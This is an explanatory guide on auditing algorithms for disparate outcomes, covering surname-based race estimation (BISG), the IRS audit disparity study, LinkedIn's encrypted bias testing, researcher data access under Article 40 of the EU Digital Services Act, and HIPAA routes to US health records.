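The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be scaled to add up to 1 across all groups. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and that a district is home to 0.3% of everyone in B but only 0.1% of everyone in A. The products are 0.40 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for B and 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for A. After scaling, a person with that surname in that district has a two-in-three chance of belonging to B, even though A was more likely based on the surname alone.

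In the exact formula, the second factor is P(place | race, surname). BISG uses P(place | race) instead, which assumes, often wrongly, that surname is unrelated to where people of the same race live. If the members of group B with this surname come mostly from one immigrant community that settled in two cities, BISG will underestimate the probability of B in those cities and overestimate it everywhere else.

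Osoba and colleagues note that the method's accuracy varies with age and that the six official categories it uses are crude. They also doubt that it will transfer to Europe soon. The US has one standard classification supported by detailed census tables, while the distinctions that matter in the EU, such as Roma descent, religion or migration background, differ between countries, as do the statistics.

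### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose the researcher uses BISG to label each of the lender's applicants A or B. Of those labelled B, 70% truly belong to B, and so do 5% of those labelled A. The true approval rates are 60% for A and 54% for B, as before. If the lender treats people according to their true group, the researcher will observe

$$\text{labelled A: } 0.95 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 54 = 59.7\%$$

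$$\text{labelled B: } 0.30 \times 60 + 0.70 \times 54 = 55.8\%$$

The true gap of 6 points appears as 3.9, because each labelled group contains people from the other one. In general,

$$\text{observed gap} = (0.70 - 0.05) \times \text{true gap}$$

and the correction is to divide by the bracket: 3.9 / 0.65 = 6.0.

The correction makes the estimated gap larger but also less precise. If 2,000 of 20,000 applicants belong to group B, the researcher would label about 1,540 people B at these rates. The margin of error on the observed gap is about 2.6 points, and dividing by 0.65 raises it to 4.0. The margin with true labels was 2.3 points, so the researcher needs about three times as many records to get the same precision.

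The 70% and 5% also have to be right for this lender's applicants, but researchers normally measure such rates on another population whose race is known. If only 60% of the lender's applicants labelled B truly belong to B, the factor is 0.55 and an observed gap of 3.9 points implies a true gap of 7.1.

A worse problem arises when approval depends on the same facts used to assign the label. For example, the lender's software might mark down certain postcodes but approve A and B at the same rate within each labelled group. Only about 1,080 of the 2,000 people in group B carry the label B, so the rest would be approved at the higher rate of people labelled A. The researcher would still see a gap of 3.9 points between the labelled groups, but the true gap between A and B would be 2.0 points. The correction would give 6.0 points, three times the true gap.

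A researcher can calculate the 2.0 figure directly by counting each person labelled B as 0.7 of a member of B and 0.3 of a member of A, and splitting the people labelled A in the same way. This fractional counting is correct if approval depends only on the label, and division is correct if approval depends only on true group. If both affect approval in the same direction, the true figure is between 2.0 and 6.0. A researcher can then report that range without knowing whether approval depends on the label, true group or both.

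### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The best-known study to take this approach is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), in which Elzayn, Smith and colleagues asked whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, and it selects returns for audit partly by algorithm.

The university researchers got access by working with staff of the US Treasury, the IRS's parent department. The joint team used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the tax year 2014. Estimating race suited the Treasury because it avoided the legal reviews that a large transfer of census records would require. Gupta and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the tax study, note that the Treasury keeps demographic analysis in its Office of Tax Analysis, separate from the units that choose whom to audit.

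The researchers used an extension of BISG to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and location. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, which correspond to fractional counting and the correction by division. The true gap lies between the two results if two conditions hold. First, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, Black taxpayers must be audited at least as often as others. Second, within each racial group, taxpayers with a higher estimated probability must be audited at least as often as those with a lower one. The team could test these conditions on taxpayers matched to voter registration files from North Carolina, where voters state their race.

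They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the low end of that range is incompatible with equal treatment. Much of the disparity came from the IRS auditing Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, more often than other claimants. In their simulations, selecting the returns with the most unpaid tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise audits that find nothing, or focusing on wrongly claimed credits, tended to raise them.

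In May 2023 the head of the IRS told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits, and the agency later announced changes to how it selects claimants of the credit for audit. So a study can establish a large disparity, and help to change the system behind it, even when nobody has recorded race. A smaller disparity would be harder to establish. If the method had put the ratio between 0.9 and 1.5, the researchers could not have said whether there was any disparity. The researchers also had no right to the records, and a private lender has less reason than the Treasury to invite academics in.

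### LinkedIn's system

Osoba and colleagues describe a system that LinkedIn uses to test its ranking algorithms for racial bias. Nobody at the company is supposed to see a member's estimated race together with their name and how the algorithm treated them. A testing team prepares the race estimates, and a separate product team holds the algorithm's scores and outcomes.

The testing team starts with the answers of the 6% of members who volunteered their race and randomly changes about one in twenty of those answers, a form of differential privacy. It calculates BISG probabilities, combines them with the altered answers, and slightly lowers any very high probability so that nobody can tell a volunteer's answer from an estimate. The two teams then match their records without showing each other whom they hold. Each team encrypts its member numbers with its own secret key and passes them to the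 other team, which encrypts them again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so the same member has the same double-encrypted code in both files. The system discards the codes after matching the records.

The product team has also encrypted its outcome values, using a scheme that lets someone add them up, or multiply them by known numbers, without being able to read them. The testing team can therefore calculate, for each racial group $j$,

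$$\text{average for group } j = \frac{\sum_i P(\text{person } i \text{ is in } j) \times \text{outcome}_i}{\sum_i P(\text{person } i \text{ is in } j)}$$

which is the fractional counting described above. It computes the top and bottom separately and multiplies both by the same random number before returning them. The product team decrypts the two figures and divides one by the other, so the random number cancels out and only the group average appears. The system repeats the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples to get a margin of error, and then destroys the keys and the individual estimates. Company rules add legal approval and a minimum group size.

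The encryption hardly affects accuracy. On invented data with known answers, the system's results were within 0.0003 of the correct values. The accuracy of the race estimates is much less clear. Osoba and colleagues compared them with the volunteers' answers using a measure of how well the probabilities fit, which doesn't give the percentage of members whose race the system gets right. Adding first names made no meaningful difference, and leaving out location made the estimates worse for smaller groups. Because volunteers differ from other members, the comparison cannot establish how well the method works for the other 94%.

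LinkedIn has reported results for two ranking systems. For one that ranks members, a test did not show that Black, Hispanic or Native American members in the top six places were ranked too low or too high relative to others nearby. For one that recommends items to members, the quality of the recommendations did not differ significantly between six racial groups.

These results are only partly reassuring, because three features of the analysis make a finding of "low bias" more likely, whether or not it is true. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that fractional counting shrinks measured disparities when many members have a name and address typical of no single group. Their margins of error also leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates. Finally, the system reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which for two equally precise groups requires a difference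 about 1.4 times as large as a standard test would.

An outsider cannot check any of this, because both teams work for LinkedIn. The encryption keeps members' data from either team, but it doesn't prove that the company tested the right algorithm or reported every result. An outside researcher could in principle replace the testing team, and Airbnb and Meta have used external facilitators in comparable systems. That would be expensive, since testing and debugging the two-party software cost LinkedIn at least ten times as much as it would for an ordinary program.

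### Whether guessing someone's ethnicity is an intrusion

Some people object to proxy inference even when it works well. A member who ignored LinkedIn's question about race has arguably declined to share it, yet the company estimates it anyway. The estimate may be wrong, and a person can hardly correct a label they don't know about. Someone could also use the label for another purpose. Osoba and colleagues warn that a dataset built to measure fairness can end up being used to discriminate, and that such harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect. EU law partly supports the objection. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data count as special category data even if they reveal a sensitive fact, in that case sexual orientation, only indirectly. A researcher who estimates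 ethnic origin from surnames should therefore expect to need an exception under Article 9, just as if they had asked people directly.

Defenders reply that an audit needs group averages and doesn't have to classify any individual. LinkedIn's system stores only probabilities and deletes them after a short time. Its designers rejected a plan to store a table of scrambled race data because it would have left members with a lasting label. Defenders also point out that the census tables are public, so a company that wanted to discriminate could already use BISG, and that refusing to measure doesn't stop software from treating groups differently. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a US coalition whose comments Gupta and colleagues quote, calls privacy "a real concern" but warns against using it as a "red herring" to avoid collecting data.

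Defenders of estimating race answer concerns about storage and misuse well, at least where the people who make the estimates are separate from the people who make decisions. Their answer on consent is weaker, because deleting an estimate afterwards doesn't mean the person agreed to it. How much that matters probably depends on the group. Estimating whether someone is Roma or Jewish has a different history from estimating their age, and a researcher who wants to do it should have to show that asking people and linking to other records would not work.

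### Bounding the answer without labelling anyone

A researcher who accepts the objection can still sometimes learn something from totals. Suppose the lender approved 700 of 1,000 applicants in a district, and the census suggests that 950 of them belong to group B. At most 700 members of B got a loan, and at least 650 did, because there were only 300 refusals. The approval rate for B there is therefore between 68% and 74%, and the researcher can calculate this without guessing any individual's ethnicity. But if only 200 of the 1,000 belong to B, the lender could have approved all of them or none. These bounds are narrow only where a group makes up nearly all of an area's applicants, or where the lender approved or refused nearly everyone.

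*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea. In its example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a public census table gives occupation by ethnicity. Neither source links savings to ethnicity. The method works through the possible combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that agree with both sources, calculates the gap in approval rates for each, and reports the smallest and largest gaps.

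They tested this on 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables. The range always contained the true gap, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average, too wide to help someone looking for a gap of 6 points. The midpoint of the possibilities was typically off by around 15 points in a single case. Its errors averaged out to almost zero across all the cases, but that doesn't help an auditor who has only one.

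The researcher can narrow the range to a single number by assuming that, within each occupation, savings don't vary with ethnicity. On real criminal justice data, an assumption of this kind gave almost exactly the true ratio of the two groups' rates. On US census income data, the estimate was off by 0.05, and a more elaborate version was off by 0.16, which could easily move a ratio from one side of the four-fifths threshold to the other.

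A wide range can be informative if all of it falls on one side of a threshold. In the census income data, every ratio consistent with the two tables was below 0.8. An outside researcher who found the same result at a real lender using only totals would have a strong case for requesting individual records.

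## Requesting platform data in the EU under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

A lender does not have to provide individual records just because there is a strong case for seeing them, but the EU does require a small number of very large online services to give researchers data for certain kinds of study. This requirement is in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Researchers ask the company for public data. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator, which can require the company to share it. Applications to regulators opened in October 2025, and none had succeeded by mid-September 2026.

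### Which operators the law covers

Article 40 applies to services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission added three services in August 2026, bringing the total to 28, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, names Meta, X, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando among the companies concerned. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed.

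Article 40 does not cover most lenders, hospitals and employers, because they don't run designated platforms. A researcher could not use it to get credit scores from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, for example. But designated platforms also influence who gets credit and work, because lenders and employers advertise on them and the platform's software helps decide which users see each ad. LinkedIn's ranking of members can affect who hears from a recruiter. LinkedIn's own tests for racial bias covered its US members, and no outsider could check them. Under Article 40, researchers can request data on how its algorithms treat people in the EU.

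### Discrimination as a systemic risk

Researchers can use Article 40 only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them. These risks, which Article 34 requires platforms to assess every year, include illegal content, harm to elections or public health, and negative effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. In a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS included non-discrimination among the risks researchers can study.

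Suppose a researcher at a Dutch university suspects that a very large platform shows ads for well-paid jobs to women less often than to men. Article 34 covers risks that stem from the design of a service, including its algorithms, so the researcher doesn't have to show that anyone intended the gap or that it is unlawful. They do have to explain why the risk is systemic. A gap across millions of users would probably be enough, though one woman missing one ad would not. It would help if the platform had named unequal ad delivery in its own risk assessment. I expect such a study would qualify, but until regulators approve some applications, nobody can be sure which studies they will accept.

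### Public and non-public data

Article 40 has separate rules for the two kinds of data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers from the Irish regulator, explains the main differences:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible data, such as public posts | Data the platform holds but does not publish |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without a research organisation | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
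| Where to apply | The platform | A national regulator |

Both require researchers to be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study a systemic risk.

Public data would not settle the question about job ads. Each very large platform has to keep a public archive of the ads it carries, so the researcher can find the job ads there, but the archive doesn't list who saw them. Public data is more useful for questions about what people post or what a marketplace charges. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants to check whether public data would meet their needs before they apply for anything else.

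X rejects about three quarters of applications for data, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to another conference report on snurb.info. These are presumably requests for public data under Article 40(12), since platforms do not decide applications for non-public data. Some of the evidence comes from researchers' own reports to a tracker at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, and people with a grievance may be more likely to report. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain by the quality of the applications alone.

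In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and partly over its paid verification badges and ad archive. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) cites the fine, along with commitments the Commission accepted from AliExpress, as an example of how it enforces the duty to share public data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

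The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA, including its rules on non-public data. It is less certain that a researcher could sue a platform directly, since Peers notes that the EU courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act.

### Applying for non-public data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), later numbered 2025/2050, sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data. It is a delegated act, a detailed regulation that the Commission adopts under powers in the Digital Services Act.

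The researcher first has to work out what data the platform holds. Each platform must publish a catalogue that describes the data researchers can request, how it is structured, and suggested ways of giving access. Weller called the catalogues "underdeveloped and highly superficial", in Bruns' summary of her talk. Researchers may also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out. The delegated act's examples of data they can request include users' profile information, the content each user saw and responded to, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the targeting and price of ads.

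Another example is the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives two versions of a feature to different users and compares what happens. These could be very useful for explaining a disparate outcome. If the platform assigned users at random and women saw fewer well-paid job ads under the new version, the new version caused the drop. Ordinary records could show the drop but would not rule out other explanations, such as a change in which employers were advertising.

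To be eligible, everyone on the research team must prove their affiliation with a research organisation, for instance with an employment contract, and declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project. Coimisiún na Meán warns that disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough. The team must also commit to publishing its results free of charge. Journalists with no research affiliation cannot get non-public data. Civil-society organisations may qualify if they conduct scientific research mainly to support a public interest mission. Researchers do not have to be based in the EU.

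The application describes and justifies the data and sets out the research plan, time frame and funding. For the job ads, a sensible request might be for three months of counts of how often each ad appeared to men and to women, by age band and country. To find out whether men and women with similar profiles see different ads, the researcher would need pseudonymised rows instead. The application must explain that choice, the privacy risks and how the team will reduce them. A team that wants to compare two platforms has to file two applications.

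Every member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that assesses these applications. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the coordinator in their research organisation's country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. For most very large platforms, the deciding coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which encourages EU researchers to apply through their local coordinator because it expects so many applications.

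The deciding coordinator has 80 working days from submission to decide on an application. It can take longer in justified cases if it tells the researcher why and gives a new date. If it approves the application, the applicants become vetted researchers for that project only, and the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request". The request specifies which data the platform must provide, when access begins and ends, and the conditions of access. The coordinator also publishes a summary, so later applicants can see what others obtained.

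### Conditions of access

The coordinator sets the conditions case by case, according to how sensitive the data is. It may let the platform send the data to the researchers, or require the researchers to work in a secure environment where they can analyse records without removing them. The company that runs the environment must log who enters it and give the researchers enough computing power for their project.

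The delegated act also bars platforms from limiting the use of standard analytical tools, or requiring researchers to delete or refresh their data, in ways that may hinder the research, unless the reasoned request specifies these conditions. Platforms must supply the codebooks and change logs that researchers need to understand the data. For the job ads, a change log could show that the platform replaced its ad-ranking software halfway through the three months.

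Vetted researchers may not show the data to peer reviewers or colleagues outside the approved team, or reuse it for another project. Adding a team member requires a new application. These rules protect users but make errors harder to catch, because anyone who wants to check a published gap against the same records has to go through the whole procedure themselves. The regulator can also end access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions, according to a note by the law firm Matheson, republished by Mondaq.

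### How a platform can object

A platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment to a reasoned request. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

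A platform cannot cite users' privacy as a separate ground for objecting, because the coordinator has already considered it when setting the conditions. It can cite commercial secrecy, but this is a weak ground. According to the preamble to the delegated act, commercial considerations should not lead to an automatic refusal, though they can justify stricter security. If the platform in the example said that its ad data would expose employers' bidding strategies, the coordinator could move the analysis to a secure environment or remove the price column, which the study doesn't need.

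If the coordinator rejects the amendment, the platform can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part. It may invite the researcher to join, and if the mediation fails, its earlier decision stands. Either side can still go to court. The full sequence has these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
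| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

These add up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks, not counting extensions, public holidays or lawsuits. A doctoral student could plan around that, but a newsroom or campaign group trying to influence a current decision would find it harder.

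Researchers whose applications fail have fewer options than platforms, because only a platform can start mediation under the delegated act. The coordinator must tell the researchers its reasons, and they can file a new application or challenge the decision under the law of the coordinator's country.

### Legal bases under the GDPR

The platform and the researcher each need their own legal basis under the GDPR. The delegated act's preamble explains that Article 40(4) places a legal obligation on the platform, which is an accepted basis under the GDPR, for any processing needed to provide the requested data. For special category data, the preamble relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. A platform therefore can't refuse a reasoned request on the grounds that the GDPR prohibits sharing. These provisions cover only the data in the request, so they wouldn't cover extra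 columns that an employee added to be helpful.

Researchers must name their own legal basis in the application. The coordinator checks that it is either a task in the public interest, which suits many public universities, or a legitimate interest, which a non-profit is more likely to use. For special category data, the researcher must also rely on the exception for substantial public interest or the one for scientific research. Both exceptions rest on EU or national law, so the Dutch researcher may have to find a suitable provision in Dutch law. Consent is not on the delegated act's list, which makes sense because the records cover millions of users whom researchers cannot contact.

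The job-ad study compares men with women, so it doesn't need special category data to define its groups. A study of ethnic origin would be much harder. The DSA bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special category data, which leaves them little reason to record ethnicity. A platform that doesn't record it can ask for the data request to be amended on the ground that it has no access to the data, and Article 40 does not require it to create any. The researcher could instead request names and locations and estimate ethnicity from them, but this would be far more intrusive, and the method works poorly in most of Europe. Article 40 is therefore much better suited to measuring gaps by sex or age than by ethnic origin.

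### Who is responsible for the data

The delegated act assigns responsibility for the personal data in applications, such as researchers' names and contracts. Each coordinator is a controller, and the Commission, which hosts the application portal, is a processor that handles data on a controller's behalf. The act does not designate a controller for the platform's records, so the GDPR's usual test applies. Presumably the platform is the controller when it extracts and supplies the records, and the researcher's university is the controller when the team analyses them.

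The division is less clear if the analysis takes place in the platform's own secure environment, because the platform stores the data and logs the work while the researchers decide what to calculate. A team from two universities also needs an agreement on which university is responsible for a breach. It is best to settle these questions before the coordinator issues its request, since the platform may not add conditions on personal data afterwards. If the data will leave the EU, the parties also need a transfer mechanism that the GDPR recognises.

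The European Data Protection Board could have clarified this in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which it adopted in final form on 17 September. The guidelines have sections on illegal content, deceptive design, advertising, recommender systems, minors and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access to data. The only "Article 40" in the section headings is Article 40 of the GDPR, which deals with codes of conduct.

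Some of the Board's other points matter to researchers indirectly. It expects DSA and GDPR regulators to consult each other, and the delegated act allows a coordinator to ask a privacy regulator for advice on an application. The Board also says it "cannot be excluded" that a recommender system makes a "decision" under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions when it shows someone specific content, notably where this can have serious consequences for that person. Hiding job ads from someone might be an example. The people affected would then have rights that don't depend on a researcher's findings.

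The Board adds that where systemic risks are identified, the GDPR probably requires platforms to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks that a use of data poses to people and how to reduce them. For researchers, Coimisiún na Meán says that an assessment is mandatory if the processing is likely to pose a high risk, and good practice if that is unclear. I would write one for any study that uses individual-level records, because the delegated act gives it as an example of how a team can show it has considered the risks.

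### Applications so far

Access to non-public data was supposed to begin in February 2024, but the European Commission did not adopt the delegated act until July 2025, and the portal opened that October. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications. The Commission said most sought data from social media platforms and focused on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites an official who said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that national regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start.

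Four months later, coordinators had still approved none of the applications, according to Bruns' report of 16 September, and no approval seems to have been reported since. Even an application that arrived on 19 May would have reached its 80th working day by about 10 September. So practically all of the 49 must have been rejected, sent back, given a longer deadline or withdrawn. According to Weller, coordinators reviewed applications very closely and went through several rounds with researchers before considering approval.

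Platforms have had little chance to obstruct access to non-public data, so this record doesn't show that they are doing so. They can object only after they receive a reasoned request, and the Irish regulator had not issued any when the law firm Matheson wrote *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, some time after February 2026. So far the obstacle has been the application stage, where researchers have to satisfy regulators who are new to the job.

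### A rejected request for TikTok data

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe a rejected data request. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams on TikTok seemed to have helped amplify some candidates unfairly. Harm to elections is a systemic risk under Article 34, and the Commission had already begun investigating TikTok over election risks.

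The researchers requested two kinds of TikTok data. The first was public data, such as posts with certain hashtags or from certain accounts, that was hard to collect because TikTok's research interface worked badly. The second was non-public data, including content that users had reported, records of reshares outside TikTok, and internal guidelines for enforcing the platform's rules. The researchers' security plans followed the standards they had used to win research grants. Two members of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work.

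The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator sent its rejection on 19 February 2026, around the 80-day limit. The application had failed five of the seven conditions:

1. The team had not proved its members' status as researchers.
2. It had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
3. It had not sufficiently shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential.
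4. It had not justified the data and time frames well enough.
5. It had not sufficiently explained what it would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The first and most avoidable failure was the language of the documents. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but they had sent documents that were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. The team had assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, as it had in the Netherlands, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. The Irish regulator made the decision, and the whole case came under Irish law.

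By elimination, the team met the other two conditions, which are disclosing its funding and studying a systemic risk. That is mildly encouraging for research on disparate outcomes, because it suggests that the topic was not the problem. But election interference on TikTok was an easy case because the Commission was already investigating it, and a study of job ads would need a fuller argument that it concerns a systemic risk.

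Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, which academics write for other academics, when it was a legal procedure whose outcome could be challenged in court. They now see it as "an institutional application with a researcher's face", and recommend involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also regret applying before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published much of their guidance. They point out that incomplete applications lengthen the queue for everyone else at the Irish regulator, which has limited resources.

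They also defend the heavy burden of proof, because vetted researchers may see some of the most sensitive data that platforms hold, and the public would be dismayed if regulators handed it over without strict safeguards. I find this convincing for individual viewing histories, but less so for totals or for internal guidelines, which needn't contain any personal data. The delegated act lets coordinators match the conditions of access to the sensitivity of the data, and they could reasonably do the same for the paperwork. Until they do, a researcher's best chance is probably a narrow request for data that is as close to anonymous as the research question allows.

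### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch filed a request of roughly that kind with the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules. Google had begun placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. AlgorithmWatch suspected that people were reading the summaries instead of visiting news sites, and that the loss of visitors threatened media pluralism, another systemic risk. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*.

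Totals could answer that question, so users' privacy should be a minor issue. Google might well object on grounds of commercial confidentiality instead. The request will also test whether coordinators accept a civil-society group as a research organisation. Bruns writes that only researchers at academic institutions can apply, but the Irish regulator's guidance describes eligibility more broadly.

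AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have the data yet, and the outcome of its request is not known. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the organisation "is already using" vetted-researcher access to investigate AI Overviews. But they link to a press release in which AlgorithmWatch says only that it is requesting data from Google. Their article appeared on 4 September 2026, twelve days before the conference report that coordinators had approved nobody.

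### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, among other ways. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Vermeulen and Lemoine put the search function's EU users at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation.

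OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has four months to meet its new duties, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Xinhua also reports four months but gives the deadline as "the end of November", which is only three months after the designation. Once the duties begin, researchers will be able to apply for ChatGPT's data under Article 40. The Irish regulator is the coordinator for ChatGPT, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), so it will decide on their applications.

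It is less clear which data researchers can ask for. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. On that reading, ordinary chats would fall outside the rules. But Article 34 also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. They argue that even if it isn't, researchers could study how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

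The scope of Article 40 matters for research on disparate outcomes. A researcher might want to know whether ChatGPT suggests lower salaries to women than to men who ask for advice before a job interview. Its answers are probably covered if it searches the web for current pay, but they may not be if it answers from the model alone, although the user might not notice any difference. Researchers could instead send in questions from invented men and women, but this would have the same limits as testing a lender with invented applicants.

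Chat records would also pose a greater privacy risk than ad counts. People tell chatbots about their health, religion and relationships, so a file of conversations could contain special category data about almost anyone in it. A coordinator would almost certainly require a secure environment. For the salary question, researchers could reduce the risk by requesting only the suggested figure, the user's sex and the type of job, if OpenAI could extract them. But OpenAI may not know a user's sex and might have to infer it from the conversation, which Article 40 doesn't clearly oblige it to do.

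## Using US health records under HIPAA

The United States has nothing like Article 40 for hospitals, so researchers there depend on hospitals being willing to share their records. These records are often well suited to studying disparate outcomes. Many hospitals ask patients their race, so researchers don't have to guess it, and they record how patients fared later, regardless of what the software predicted. The main federal privacy law for these records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), together with a set of regulations called the Privacy Rule.

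### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA binds health insurers, providers that bill electronically, and the clearinghouses that process their claims. The regulations call these organisations covered entities. HIPAA also binds their business associates, the contractors that handle patient records on their behalf. A company that calculates risk scores from a hospital's records is a business associate and may share those records only as its contract with the hospital allows, so a researcher should normally approach the hospital first.

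HIPAA usually does not cover fitness trackers, period-tracking apps or chatbots that people consult about symptoms, because the companies behind them are not working for a provider or insurer. The same AI company may be a business associate when it summarises notes for a hospital but fall outside HIPAA when it answers questions from the public. Consumer protection law, some state laws and the company's own promises still limit what it may share from its public service. These records may not be easier to get, because no law obliges the company to share them and it may have no established procedure for research requests.

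HIPAA requires covered entities to disclose records only when patients ask for their own or when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) checks compliance. Its research provisions permit disclosure but don't require it. Under the current text of *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital "may" release certain data if it meets the conditions, but it can also turn down a study that meets all of them.

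### Five routes to patient records

With a patient's written authorisation, a hospital can share any information the form covers, including names. This permits any analysis, but only of people who sign. Collecting signatures from 50,000 past patients is hardly practical. Those who sign may also differ from those who don't, as was probably true of LinkedIn's volunteers.

A review board, usually the institutional review board that oversees the ethics of research on people, can waive the need for authorisation. It must find that the study poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without identifiable records. The researchers need a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as soon as possible. The hospital may share only what the study reasonably needs, but it can usually rely on the board's paperwork to establish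 what the study needs. For six years, the hospital must also be able to tell patients who ask that it disclosed their records.

A limited data set leaves out 16 kinds of identifier, such as names, street addresses, phone numbers and medical record numbers, but can keep exact dates, towns and ZIP codes. HIPAA doesn't require a review board's approval for this route, although a university may. The hospital and the recipient must sign a data use agreement that sets out who may use the data and for what. The recipient must safeguard the data, report any misuse, and not identify or contact anyone in it. HHS created this route in 2002 after hearing concerns that its de-identification standard could curtail important research, according to commentary reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. A limited data set can contain birth date, ZIP code and sex, which Sweeney used to find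 Governor Weld's hospital record, so patients' privacy depends heavily on the recipient following the agreement.

HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data, and a hospital can de-identify records in two ways. One is Safe Harbor, which requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include almost everything that must be removed from a limited data set, plus every part of a date except the year and any geography smaller than a state. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. It must put everyone aged 90 or over in one category, and it must not know of any way to identify someone from what remains.

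The other way to de-identify records is expert determination. A person with statistical expertise examines the data and documents that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". The rule doesn't give a number for "very small". An expert might approve months and counties in data for a trusted university, but only years and states in a public download.

| Route | What the hospital removes | Who approves, besides the hospital | Disparity analysis that remains possible |
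|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Anything the form doesn't cover | Each patient | Any, but only for people who sign |
| Waiver | Anything the study doesn't need | A review board | Nearly any, including matching to other records |
| Limited data set | 16 kinds of direct identifier | Nobody, but the recipient signs an agreement | Gaps by recorded race, with exact dates and ZIP codes |
| Safe Harbor | 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates | Nobody | Gaps by recorded race, year by year |
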